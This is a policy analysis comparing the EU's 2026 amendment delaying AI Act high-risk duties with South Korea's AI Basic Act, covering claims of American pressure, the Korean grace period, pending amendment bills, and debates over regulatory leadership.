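The delay will also have effects after December 2027 because of an exemption for older systems. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model.

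A company that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements, and those employers will not have a deployer's duties for it either. Under the original timetable, only tools launched before August 2026 would have been exempt, so the postponement exempts another 16 months of new products. How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign their software and on what authorities count as a significant change.

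### How the Digital Omnibus on AI became law

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, in a package that also covered data protection and cybersecurity. The proposal set no fixed start date for the high-risk duties. According to *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the duties would have begun once standards and other support were available, and at most 16 months later than planned. This would have shortened the delay if the standards had come early, but companies would not have known which date to prepare for.

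The European Parliament preferred fixed dates. It adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Members also added the ban on "nudifier" apps and wanted existing generative systems to mark their output by 2 November, a month earlier than the final law requires.

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had to agree on a text, but their second round of talks failed. Agence Europe's *'AI omnibus'* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, was nevertheless "very confident" about the next meeting, on 6 May. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May.

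The Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records. Support had fallen from 89 to 65 per cent of the members taking part, mostly because more abstained. The Council then approved the amendment by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

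White & Case explain that the EU separated the AI amendment from the rest of the package and sped it up to beat that deadline. By spring 2026, rejecting it would have meant starting the high-risk duties in August without the standards, so even members who disliked the Commission's approach had a practical reason not to block it.

### The evidence of American pressure

At an international summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation as excessive. Park lists this speech among the events that preceded the Digital Omnibus on AI. The same month, the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for consumers to sue over harm caused by AI. Gülen (2025) reports that Virkkunen denied acting under American pressure and said the withdrawal was part of an effort to cut red tape. In *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, Mügge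 and Saari (2025) were already asking whether the EU was adapting to circumstances or giving in.

By March, lawmakers who had helped write the EU AI Act were warning against weakening it. Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reported that they were concerned about American lobbying and pressure from the Trump administration.

American technology companies lobbied openly, but much of their criticism was about general-purpose models. In *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*, Nover quotes Joel Kaplan of Meta as saying that the code of practice for these models imposed "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements". The amendment did not postpone that code or the underlying duties.

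The trade threats were mostly about laws other than the EU AI Act. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. In a joint trade statement that month, the EU and the United States committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the statement did not name the AI Act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later made lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium conditional on changes to two EU laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, according to *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* from CEPA, a Washington think tank. Lutnick made this demand in Brussels a few days after the Commission published its proposal, so it cannot have prompted the proposal, but it could have influenced the negotiations that followed.

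The most direct evidence is a Financial Times report of 7 November 2025, also published in The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025). A senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about possible changes to the Act and other technology laws. The article also describes fears in Brussels that Trump might cut off intelligence or weapons for Ukraine, or start a trade war.

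This shows that the two sides probably discussed the Act before the proposal came out, but not much about what the discussions achieved. The official was anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act*, 2025). "Engaging" could mean negotiating changes or only explaining them, and the article does not report which changes the Americans asked for.

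### The European reasons for a delay

The EU's shift towards lighter regulation began before Trump returned to office. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that called for simpler digital rules. A new Commission took office that December, and CEPA's *The Washington Effect* notes that this Commission, unlike the previous one, had committed itself to competitiveness and simplification. Both facts show that the EU was looking for rules to cut before Vance spoke in Paris, though they did not make a delay to the high-risk duties inevitable.

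Late technical standards were a more specific problem. The Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, for example, and a standard can specify how to measure accuracy and what to record. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without standards, companies could still have tried to comply, but each would have had to interpret the requirements for itself.

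National authorities were late as well. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) quotes Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents companies that test and certify products. Taidi said that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and that assessment bodies could not get official status until those authorities existed. The maker of a biometric system that needed an outside assessment might therefore have found nobody qualified to do it. The council's members earn money from such assessments, so they had little reason to exaggerate the case for postponing them.

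The amending regulation gives these two problems as its official reasons. But it also cites late "common specifications" and guidance, and the Commission is responsible for much of these. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026, but it released only a draft, in May. It was therefore postponing the duties partly because its own work was late. The Commission could have put more effort into meeting the August 2026 date if it had been determined to keep it, but its slowness is not evidence of American influence.

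Some European companies and governments wanted a delay too. In July 2025 more than forty chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the high-risk duties. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) describes opposition in industries from banking to energy, and lists European technology groups, American cloud companies and the Trump administration as sources of pressure.

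The Commission's change of position is the hardest part to explain. It rejected the executives' request in July, and Euronews (2025) reported in September that it was still resisting a pause, but in November it proposed one.

However, the change was smaller than it looks. IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting* quotes Yvo Volman, a senior Commission official, telling members of the Parliament on 22 September that there would be no "overall moratorium". Volman did not rule out delaying particular parts of the Act when they asked. It also became clear in autumn 2025 how few member states had met the August deadline. But the change came soon after the trade deal with Washington, so the timing is consistent with both explanations.

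### What did the Commission say about American influence?

Digital Watch's *EU refuses to soften tech laws for Trump trade deal* reports that Virkkunen had publicly ruled out weakening EU technology laws in return for a trade agreement. On the day of the Financial Times story, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the concerns came from industry and member states. Asked about American pressure, Regnier said that the EU listens to concerns but that a third country does not decide its laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025).

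That answer does not contradict the anonymous official, since the Commission could have discussed its plans with the Americans and still made the decision itself. The Commission also had an interest in denying that it had given way, so its denial is weak evidence.

When the proposal came out, a Commission official insisted at a briefing that "simplification is not deregulation", according to To Vima's *EU Delays ‘High Risk’ AI Rules to 2027 After Tech Pushback*. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* reports that the Commission called the changes minor adjustments but persuaded few people.

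Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Armangau that the proposal was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without that person's knowledge. Both criticisms concern the changes' effects, and they could be right even if no American had asked for the changes.

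Francine Cunningham, of the law firm Bird & Bird, pointed out that the omnibus procedure skipped the usual impact assessment and consultations. This makes the Commission's motives harder to judge, because a full assessment would have had to compare the delay with alternatives, such as a shorter delay or faster guidance. Outsiders could then have checked whether the official reasons justified 16 months.

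### Did American companies get what they wanted?

If American pressure had determined the amendment, the parts that matter most to American companies should have changed most. CCIA, a technology lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but called for bolder action. It complained that the proposal didn't raise the computing threshold for models with systemic risk, which is still 10²⁵ operations, or fix what it considered a problem in how EU copyright rules apply abroad.

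The November draft described by the Financial Times was more generous to makers of generative AI than the final law. It would have given those with systems already on the market a one-year pause and delayed fines for breaking the transparency rules until August 2027. The final law gives existing systems four extra months, and only for machine-readable marks. It also gives the AI Office more power over chatbots that run on their maker's own model, many of which are American.

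The duties that the EU did postpone apply to businesses and public bodies throughout its economy. A German bank that scores loan applicants gains as much time as an American company that sells hiring software. This breadth fits the European explanation better than the American one. It does not rule out American influence on the Commission, because the Parliament and the member states could have removed concessions that Washington wanted. The generous early draft does not prove such influence either, since it would also have benefited Mistral and other European developers.

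World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* concludes that public sources are not enough to determine how much American pressure mattered compared with the practical problems. It reports that American demands had supporters in the Commission and the member states, and that in April 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, blamed the Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation with the EU on AI. If the US government shared his view, the high-risk duties were not its main complaint.

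The EU would probably have postponed those duties even without American pressure, because the standards were not ready and its own companies and two largest member states wanted more time. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to agree, or to propose a longer delay. That is a reasonable inference, but no published document or named witness supports it.

The amendment has not satisfied the Act's European critics either. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation effort too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk requirements excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU has only gained time.

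Raposo is right that most of the requirements will be much the same when they take effect. The Commission could run short of time again. It has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. If it takes that long, companies will have only three months to use the guidance before the Annex III duties begin.

### American influence in South Korea

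American companies began lobbying on the Korean law when little of it had been written. In its 2021 submission, the Business Software Alliance advised caution about turning ethical principles into legal duties and asked for explanation requirements that depend on risk and context. In October 2025 it commented on the draft decree and guidelines. According to Park, it asked MSIT not to require outside certification, to apply the high-impact duties to AI systems instead of models, to clearly separate the responsibilities of developers and deployers, and to explain how it would use its powers of investigation.

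Park writes that the South Korean government considered the American companies' views carefully because of the country's alliance with the United States, the risk of a dispute over trade barriers, and the need to keep access to advanced American technology. His work for the presidential council on AI strategy makes him well placed to know this. But he does not connect the remark to any particular rule, so it is better evidence that the government listened than that it changed anything in response.

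The trade talks led to a joint fact sheet, dated 14 November 2025, in which South Korea and the United States agreed that American companies should not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in laws and policies on digital services, including network usage fees and the regulation of online platforms. That passage does not mention AI rules, though an American negotiator could argue that it covers them.

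The Americans got some of what they wanted. MSIT only recommends independent checks, and it has suspended most investigations for the grace period. The additional conditions for the largest models also suit American developers, who would otherwise be the most likely to have safety duties. But MSIT did nearly the opposite of what the Americans had asked on the division of responsibility. It treats companies that use AI internally as protected users, which leaves more duties with developers and sellers.

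The dates are also evidence against a simple explanation based on American pressure. MSIT published its draft rules on 17 September 2025, about two weeks before the Business Software Alliance commented on them and two months before the fact sheet. But trade talks had already begun, and American companies had been in contact with the ministry for years, so earlier influence is possible.

Park explains the softer rules mainly by domestic concerns: overlap with existing laws, the burden on companies, and the goal of making South Korea one of the top three AI powers. Korean startups were complaining that they were not ready. He also mentions a worldwide move towards lighter regulation, including American policy and the EU's omnibus. The United States could therefore have influenced South Korea indirectly, by affecting what other governments did.

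### Why South Korea kept its start date

South Korea faced similar complaints from industry, and some lawmakers introduced a bill to delay the regulatory duties. But the AI Basic Act took effect as planned on 22 January 2026, most likely because MSIT could give companies most of the benefits of a delay without postponing the duties.

The start date was in the statute, so only the National Assembly could change it. Changing it would have reopened a law that had taken more than four years to pass, and the National Human Rights Commission had urged caution about postponing the law's duties. MSIT could act on its own to narrow the rules through the decree and guidelines and to hold back fines. Park confirms that MSIT chose rule-making over amending the statute, though he does not present this as its reason for keeping the date.

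Pride may have played a part. According to Park, members of the Assembly's science committee wanted to be early movers with the first AI law, and a delay would have undermined their claim to be early. Wanting to start supporting the AI industry is a weaker explanation, because the Assembly could have postponed only the duties and let the promotional articles take effect.

It was also easier for South Korea to bring its law into force before preparations were complete. MSIT could administer it without waiting for 27 countries to name their authorities, and operators did not need technical standards or approved assessment bodies before selling a high-impact system. Companies received the final guidelines only when the Act took effect, but few risked a fine for being unprepared.

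A Korean-style grace period would have worked less well in the EU. The Commission cannot order national authorities to stop enforcing a law. Even if they had all agreed not to impose fines, a provider would still have had to sign a declaration that its high-risk system met every requirement before it could sell the system. Without standards, many providers would have had to sign without knowing whether the declaration was true.

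## Is South Korea tightening or loosening its law?

South Korea has mostly loosened its AI rules since January 2026. The National Assembly's changes since then mainly promote AI or make data easier to use, while most proposals for new duties on companies are still bills or instructions to MSIT. The main exception is a separate law that, from February 2027, will require public bodies to assess the AI they deploy.

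### The attempt to delay the duties

In April 2025, three months after the government promulgated the AI Basic Act, lawmakers introduced a bill to postpone its regulatory provisions by three years. The duties would have started in January 2029, five months after the last of the EU's postponed high-risk duties. Park records that the National Human Rights Commission objected to postponement that year in a recommendation to the Speaker of the Assembly. The bill failed, and the duties took effect on schedule.

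The presidential council on AI strategy also considered a delay. It published its AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028 in draft in December 2025 and in final form on 25 February 2026. In Item 34, on the AI Basic Act, the council writes that developers should have had enough time between the final rules and the start date to invest in safety. They had a day at most. The council says it decided to correct the law after the start date instead of delaying it because of "practical constraints", including the need to consult the Assembly.

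### What Item 34 tells MSIT to change

The council, which exists because of the AI Basic Act, expects the Act's promotional parts to help the AI industry. But it complains that the regulatory provisions and MSIT's draft rules "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". It also warns that individual ministries are pursuing AI bills that could conflict with or duplicate existing law.

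MSIT can carry out some of the council's instructions by rewriting its decree, notices and guidelines, but the others require an amendment. The table groups the instructions by subject, based on Park's list.

| Subject | Changes to MSIT's own rules | Changes to the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | Divide "users" into groups according to how they use AI | Replace "user" with "affected person" |
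| Who has duties | Lighten the load on use business operators, especially during deployment | Divide duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers |
| Developers' responsibility | Exclude general-purpose models from high-impact AI; name the responsible party after a major modification; adjust duties for open models | Clarify how far developers are responsible for later uses |
| Labelling | Define how closely an output must be linked to an operator's product | Improve the transparency rules |
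| Paperwork | Simplify records and reports; correct unworkable requirements; remove overlaps | None |

Most of these changes would reduce or clarify companies' duties, but replacing "user" with "affected person" would add duties, at least for organisations that use AI to judge other people. In Park's hiring example, developer A and reseller B must give notice to company C, which uses the software to screen applicant D. If the Assembly changed only that word, A and B would have to notify D, whom they never meet. The change would work only if the Assembly also gave duties to C, and then employers, banks and hospitals that use high-impact AI would have duties too. MSIT interpreted the Act as it did to avoid burdening so many businesses, so it has a reason to resist the change.

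MSIT has formed a task force to amend the Act, but Park is unsure how many of the council's instructions will reach the final bill. Item 34 closely resembles his own criticism of the Act, but he helped to shape the government's plan, so the item does not independently confirm that criticism.

### What has already changed

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. Park dates the amending law to 20 January 2026, and its changes are almost certainly the ones that have applied since 21 July. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that public bodies now give priority consideration to AI products and services, and that the law supports people at a disadvantage in using AI.

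The July changes also created a confirmation scheme for AI products in public purchasing. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, Hwawoo lawyer 이 (2026) points out that the scheme is separate from MSIT's procedure for confirming whether a system is high-impact. A company that sells exam-marking software to schools might therefore seek the purchasing confirmation to help it win orders, and also MSIT's high-impact confirmation, which may bring it duties.

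The new purchasing priority favours AI over other products, while the one in Article 35 favours high-impact AI that has undergone an impact assessment over high-impact AI that has not. A school could apply both, but the new priority encourages it to buy AI whether or not anyone has assessed its impact.

Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026) reported in October that a further amendment, on training data, had passed. It requires those who build training data with government money to share it through AI Hub, a public data site, and provides for a single index of where to find public and private data.

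The most important loosening is in privacy law. On 20 August the Assembly passed the revision that Jang Yeo-kyung had warned about. It lets companies develop AI with personal data they have lawfully collected. *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026), by a patent attorney at the same firm, explains that companies may do this only if pseudonymised or anonymous data would be inadequate for the purpose and the project serves a recognised public or social need. They must also take stronger safety measures and get approval from the data protection commission. The revision takes effect six months after promulgation.

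Some companies could already do this in regulatory sandboxes. In May 2026, for example, MSIT allowed a project on severe injuries to record video in a trauma room without patients' prior consent, because many arrive unconscious. The project must seek consent afterwards and remove identifying details. 권 notes that the patients in such trials, like the pedestrians filmed by delivery robots, never applied to take part in an experiment. The revision adds a similar exception to ordinary law, so data from more people who have no dealings with the developer may end up in a training set.

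### The bills of summer 2026

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August. 안 describes eight of them. The table leaves out one bill that would add children and teenagers to the groups the state must protect from harm by AI.

| Lead sponsor and party | Proposal | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | The state designates and manages models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety | Tightening |
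| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Operators set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems | Tightening |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Public bodies carry out security reviews before using AI, control access and prevent data leaks | Tightening |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | High-impact AI includes systems that significantly affect job placement, task allocation and personnel management | Tightening |
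| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | The Act states that developers may use training data that is not personal data | Loosening |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Simple editing help, such as generating a background or correcting colours, needs no label | Loosening |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Developers add machine-readable marks and services add marks that users can recognise | Clarifying |

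On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were before the Science and ICT Committee, and the public notice period was still running for the other two. None appears to have become law by early December. A lawmaker needs only nine colleagues to introduce a bill, and several of these bills had only the minimum. They show where some lawmakers see problems, but they are not a guide to what the Assembly will pass.

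Several of the bills would bring the Korean law closer to the EU AI Act. Kim Sung-won's bill would let the state designate dangerous models, as the Commission already can for models below its compute threshold. Jeon's would cover some of the workplace uses in Annex III, such as software that assigns delivery routes based on drivers' past performance. Chae's would give public bodies duties as users of AI, although MSIT treats users as parties to protect.

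Kim Hyun's bill covers AI agents, which no article of the EU AI Act addresses specifically. An AI agent carries out tasks on someone's behalf, often in several steps and through other companies' systems. Under the bill, the operator of a travel-booking agent might have to decide beforehand how much the agent can spend and whether it can open the customer's email. That would be useful because a spending limit prevents a loss that would otherwise be found only in a later review.

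Kim Woo-young's exemption for minor edits needs careful drafting. The EU also exempts standard editing from machine-readable marking, but generating a background can change what a picture means, which colour correction rarely does. For example, adding a burning building behind a politician in a real photograph makes the picture false, even though the politician's face is genuine. A sensible exemption would cover minor edits only if they did not change what the image appears to show.

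Lee's bill would give developers more certainty about material such as factory sensor readings. But a novel can be under copyright even if it contains no personal data, so authors will want to know whether the new principle would override their rights.

### Amend existing laws first

On 6 November the presidential council approved a legislative framework for ministries to follow when they propose laws on AI. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that lawmakers and the government had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. That is roughly 4.7 times as many a month. *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026) reports that the council wants to keep these laws consistent as demand for them spreads through fields such as medicine, manufacturing and education.

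Under the framework, a ministry should first try to solve a problem by amending the AI Basic Act, another existing law, or the rules made under either. For example, if hospitals needed new rules for diagnostic AI, the health ministry would consider changing medical law before proposing a separate AI statute. The framework makes an exception for defence and national security, where the council prefers a separate law because the AI Basic Act does not apply. It also allows separate laws where speed matters to industry, as with AI data centres.

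For businesses, the council wants to clarify existing requirements more than add new ones. It would still legislate quickly if misuse of AI created a real danger to people's lives, safety or fundamental rights that existing laws could not address. The framework is therefore cautious about duties meant to prevent harms that have not yet appeared. As MSIT presents it, much of the high-impact regime consists of such duties.

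Ha Jung-woo, the council's vice-chair, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, according to the Electronic Times' *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (2026). The framework responds to the complaint in Item 34 about uncoordinated bills, but it is addressed to ministries and does not stop lawmakers from introducing their own bills. Park cites an OECD figure that the executive initiates only 6 per cent of South Korea's primary laws. The framework could have more influence than this figure suggests, because ministries often ask lawmakers to introduce bills for them, which avoids the public notice and impact analysis required for government bills.

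Ten days later, on 16 November, ZDNet Korea reported in a headline that the government would supplement the AI Basic Act to support innovation by companies. That plan fits the parts of Item 34 that ease duties better than new duties for employers and banks, though an amendment could include both.

### What companies, campaigners and scholars want

Companies and scholars broadly agree that the Act should divide duties more clearly. The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies including the platforms Naver and Kakao, sent MSIT 19 requests in October. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026) reports that the federation wants a company that turns ordinary business software into a high-impact service to take over responsibility for the risks. The EU already has such a rule, and Item 34 is a request for MSIT to settle the same question.

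The federation also wants a clear distinction between internal AI that is not high-impact and services for outside customers. It would also treat AI shared by companies in the same group as internal if they meet security requirements. This is reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings. The request would not exempt a bank that screens loan applicants with its own software, because that use is high-impact.

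The federation's request to abolish the duty to publish summaries of high-impact plans is harder to accept. It says much of the content is core technical information and companies can disclose little of it anyway. Under its proposal, developers would instead have to give the information to the companies that offer services with their AI. Those companies would benefit, but job applicants and patients would lose one of the few ways they have to learn how a system works. The Assembly could require developers to share this information and also keep the public summary, especially as operators can already leave out trade secrets.

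The federation would also limit "generative AI" to systems meant to create things such as text, pictures and video. It fears that the current definition, which refers to imitating the structure of input data, could cover a model that only calculates a score or probability. That reading seems strained, but ruling it out would do the public little harm.

Some companies are still waiting for final rules. MSIT's guideline excludes research tools from the high-impact duties, but drug companies cannot tell whether the exclusion covers AI that predicts a compound's toxicity. By late October, nine months after the Act took effect, MSIT had not finalised either its March draft notice on high-impact duties or its July draft notice on safety for the most powerful models. The delay to the safety notice matters more because only that notice can bind developers.

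Start-ups also want clearer criteria, but they complain mainly about labelling and the cost of compliance. Kim Woo-young's bill would help start-ups that make editing tools, and Item 34 would help small resellers.

The civil society groups that campaigned for EU-style bans want stronger protection for people who never chose to use AI. Item 34 would partly meet this demand by protecting affected persons, but neither it nor any of the eight bills that 안 describes includes bans.

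Legal scholars disagree about how much new regulation the country needs. Park would remove from the Act most duties that arise during deployment, leave deployment risks largely to sector laws, and eventually replace MSIT's detailed procedures with international standards. His approach depends on sector laws protecting people well, and the gaps in rejected applicants' rights show that they don't always do so.

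Speakers at a September meeting of administrative lawyers argued that people must be able to get an explanation of public bodies' AI decisions and object to them, according to the Electronic Times' *“공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야”* (2026). The government is planning AI agents that offer welfare benefits to people who have not applied. Someone the agent overlooks may never know there was a decision to challenge, so a right to object would also require some form of notice.

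In November Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, made the most far-reaching proposal: graded licences for AI researchers and developers, and identifiers, like car number plates, for AI that acts autonomously. The Electronic Times' *“연구개발자엔 면허증, AI엔 번호판…'행동하는 AI' 시대 제도 혁신 필요”* (2026) reports Yoon's argument that reviewing products before release is not enough for autonomous AI. An identifier could help an investigator find out whose agent emptied a bank account. Licensing developers would be a much larger step, and it conflicts with the council's preference for clarifying rules over adding them.

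Jung Joon-hwa, the legislative researcher, takes a position between these. At the seminar 김 covered, Jung called for records detailed enough to reconstruct an accident and for rules on which of an agent's actions a person must approve beforehand. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and checking only at the end could be too late. But Jung also wants the government to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before the Assembly adopts it.

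### Which changes are likely?

The Assembly will probably pass clarifications first. Both main parties have proposed changes to labelling, industry wants them, and they fit the November framework. New duties are most plausible for powerful models and agents, because the president has already told ministries to prepare for losing access to Mythos, and the framework allows quick action against serious dangers. Some of these duties could end up outside the AI Basic Act, because the council prefers a separate security law.

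Protection for affected persons is less certain. It has the council's support and would correct the Act's most serious weakness, but it would create duties for many businesses that have none now. If the government proposes only the changes that companies want, the amendment will not improve protection for people like applicant D.

The amendment could also delay enforcement. The grace period may end as early as 22 January 2027, but MSIT would find it awkward to start fining developers and resellers for breaching duties that it is preparing to move to someone else. That gives it a reason to extend the grace period, at least for high-impact AI, until the Assembly decides who should have those duties.

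## Could South Korea become the global leader in AI safety regulation?

South Korea is ahead of the EU on timing. Its duties for high-impact AI are in force, while the EU's duties for high-risk AI start only in December 2027. But the Korean law is less strict and gives the government less control over the most powerful models. Neither side has much of an enforcement record, and there is little sign that other countries are copying the Korean law.

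The claim that South Korea could lead comes from a short Semafor article of 23 January 2026, the day after the AI Basic Act took effect. Semafor called South Korea the second major government, after the EU, to impose sweeping rules on AI. It wrote that South Korea "could emerge as the global leader in AI safety regulation" because the EU was pausing some of its own rules under pressure from the Trump administration.

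The delay was still only a proposal at that point, so the EU had not paused anything. Semafor was right that a delay was likely, but nobody has shown that American pressure caused it. The same article noted that Korean penalties are lighter than the EU's, which weakens the claim that South Korea could lead if leading means having the toughest law.

But leadership can also mean being the first country to apply a complete AI law, having the strictest rules, enforcing them most actively, doing the most about dangerous models, or writing the law that other countries copy.

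### First in the world, or second?

*South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) reports that the South Korean government called its Act "the world's first comprehensive body of laws to regulate artificial intelligence". But the law professor Kyoungjin Choi calls South Korea the second to enact such a law, after the EU. Lawyers at two firms take the same view in Choi, Ko and colleagues' *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*.

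The EU passed its law first but is applying it in stages, while South Korea passed its law later and applied all the duties on one day. Park therefore describes the Korean regime as the first horizontal one in the world to be "fully implemented".

Even that narrower title is doubtful. Kazakhstan's AI law entered into force on 18 January 2026, four days before South Korea's, and The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment* describes it as a comprehensive framework. Unlike the Korean Act, Kazakhstan's law bans some practices. Mammadov (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law* that it sorts systems by risk and prohibits manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and recognising emotions without consent. In his footnotes, Park also lists Peru among the countries with horizontal rules, and the decree that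 implements Peru's 2023 law took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as the Korean Act.

South Korea's Act was fully in force in January, but "fully implemented" overstates its progress. Nine months later, MSIT had still not finalised its notices on high-impact AI and on the safety of the largest models. Lee, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also judged the country's preparations during 2025 insufficient. Park could answer that the Kazakh and Peruvian rules are even less complete.

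South Korea's lead over the EU matters more than whether it is called the global leader, but the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) interprets "high-impact" AI narrowly, so that lead covers few of the products in use today.

### What did South Korea lose by going early?

Mok, a researcher at Stanford University, argues that a country that regulates first cannot learn from anyone else's mistakes. He cites a survey of 101 local AI startups by the Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group. It found that 98 per cent had no system for complying with the Act, and nearly half said they did not know its details. The group's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, asked, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?"

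Mok's main precedent is a Korean law that required people to register under their real names on websites and online games. In 2011 hackers broke into many of the databases and exposed the personal data of millions of people. The Constitutional Court struck the requirement down the following year. He also cites data protection laws from 2020, under which people responsible for data breaches faced up to two years in prison. By 2023 lawmakers had mostly replaced those penalties with smaller fines and corrective measures.

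These examples are only partly relevant. The real-name rule did harm because it made websites collect information worth stealing, and the AI Basic Act does not create such a store. The data protection laws began with harsh penalties that lawmakers had to soften, whereas the AI Basic Act began with small fines and a grace period. Mok is more convincing about haste in general. South Korea could read the EU's text but could not see how the high-risk duties worked in practice, because nobody had applied them yet.

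He also warns that waiting for MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact could delay new services, since confirmation can take 30 days and MSIT can extend that by another 30. But confirmation is optional, so a startup that is fairly sure its product is not high-impact can launch immediately and accept some legal risk.

*South Korea hopes to become AI leader* (Mulrenan, 2026) quotes a related objection from Markus Beham, a law professor who co-chairs the International Bar Association's human rights committee. Beham thinks being a pioneer in regulation is counterproductive as an end in itself. He wants rules that take developers' needs into account but also give people some form of redress when AI violates their rights. The Korean Act offers little redress, so its early start did not do much for people harmed by AI.

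### Is the Korean law strict, and does MSIT enforce it?

The EU AI Act is stricter on most points, including its bans and the size of its fines, but South Korea's law is stricter on a few details, such as visible marks on deepfakes.

Article 40 of the Korean Act does give MSIT one strong power, which is to order a company to "cease or correct" a violation. *The Law of Stop* (2026) therefore includes these orders in its study of legal powers to halt AI systems. On that reading, MSIT could order a company to stop providing a high-impact system until the company had a risk management plan and people to oversee the AI. That would be a serious sanction, although a company that refused would risk only the usual small fine.

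In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, which discusses the draft decree of September 2025, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min argues that the government deliberately made the law weak to protect companies. First, it delayed the consequences with a grace period, which MSIT wrote was meant to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Second, it kept the rules narrow. MSIT could have used the decree to add fields to the high-impact list but added none, and it set a compute threshold that few models would reach. Min also takes the renaming of the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee as a sign that growth had replaced oversight as its purpose.

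Events have mostly supported Min. The grace period now covers most investigations as well as fines, so it is broader than the one he criticised. But he overstates the problem when he calls the framework "largely an empty shell", because the duties still bind companies during the grace period.

Min expects meaningful oversight to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which has its own enforcement agency. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lends this view some support, arguing that researchers should assess all of a country's relevant laws and policies together and that a study of the AI Basic Act alone would miss protections in Korean data law. Privacy law can help when software rejects a job applicant, at least if the rejection is fully automated. It is much less useful against a model that finds a flaw in a power company's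 software without using anyone's personal data. The Assembly also loosened the Personal Information Protection Act in August 2026, after Min wrote.

On actual enforcement, neither side has a clear record of fines, but the EU is better placed to build one while MSIT holds back.

### What did the study in *Laws* find?

*Regulatory Governance of AI in the Generative AI Era* (Bang, 2026), published in the journal *Laws* on 13 May 2026, compares the wording, structure and purpose of the two acts. It covers the difference between "high-impact" and "high-risk", the legal status of self-regulation, and who becomes liable when AI causes harm. Comparing legal texts can reveal gaps in a law's design, but it cannot measure how companies behave.

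Bang finds that the Korean term reduces compliance costs and spares companies the stigma of a "high-risk" label. But Bang finds that its definition may be too vague to satisfy the constitutional principle that laws must be clear, and that South Korea lacks the institutions needed to make self-regulation work.

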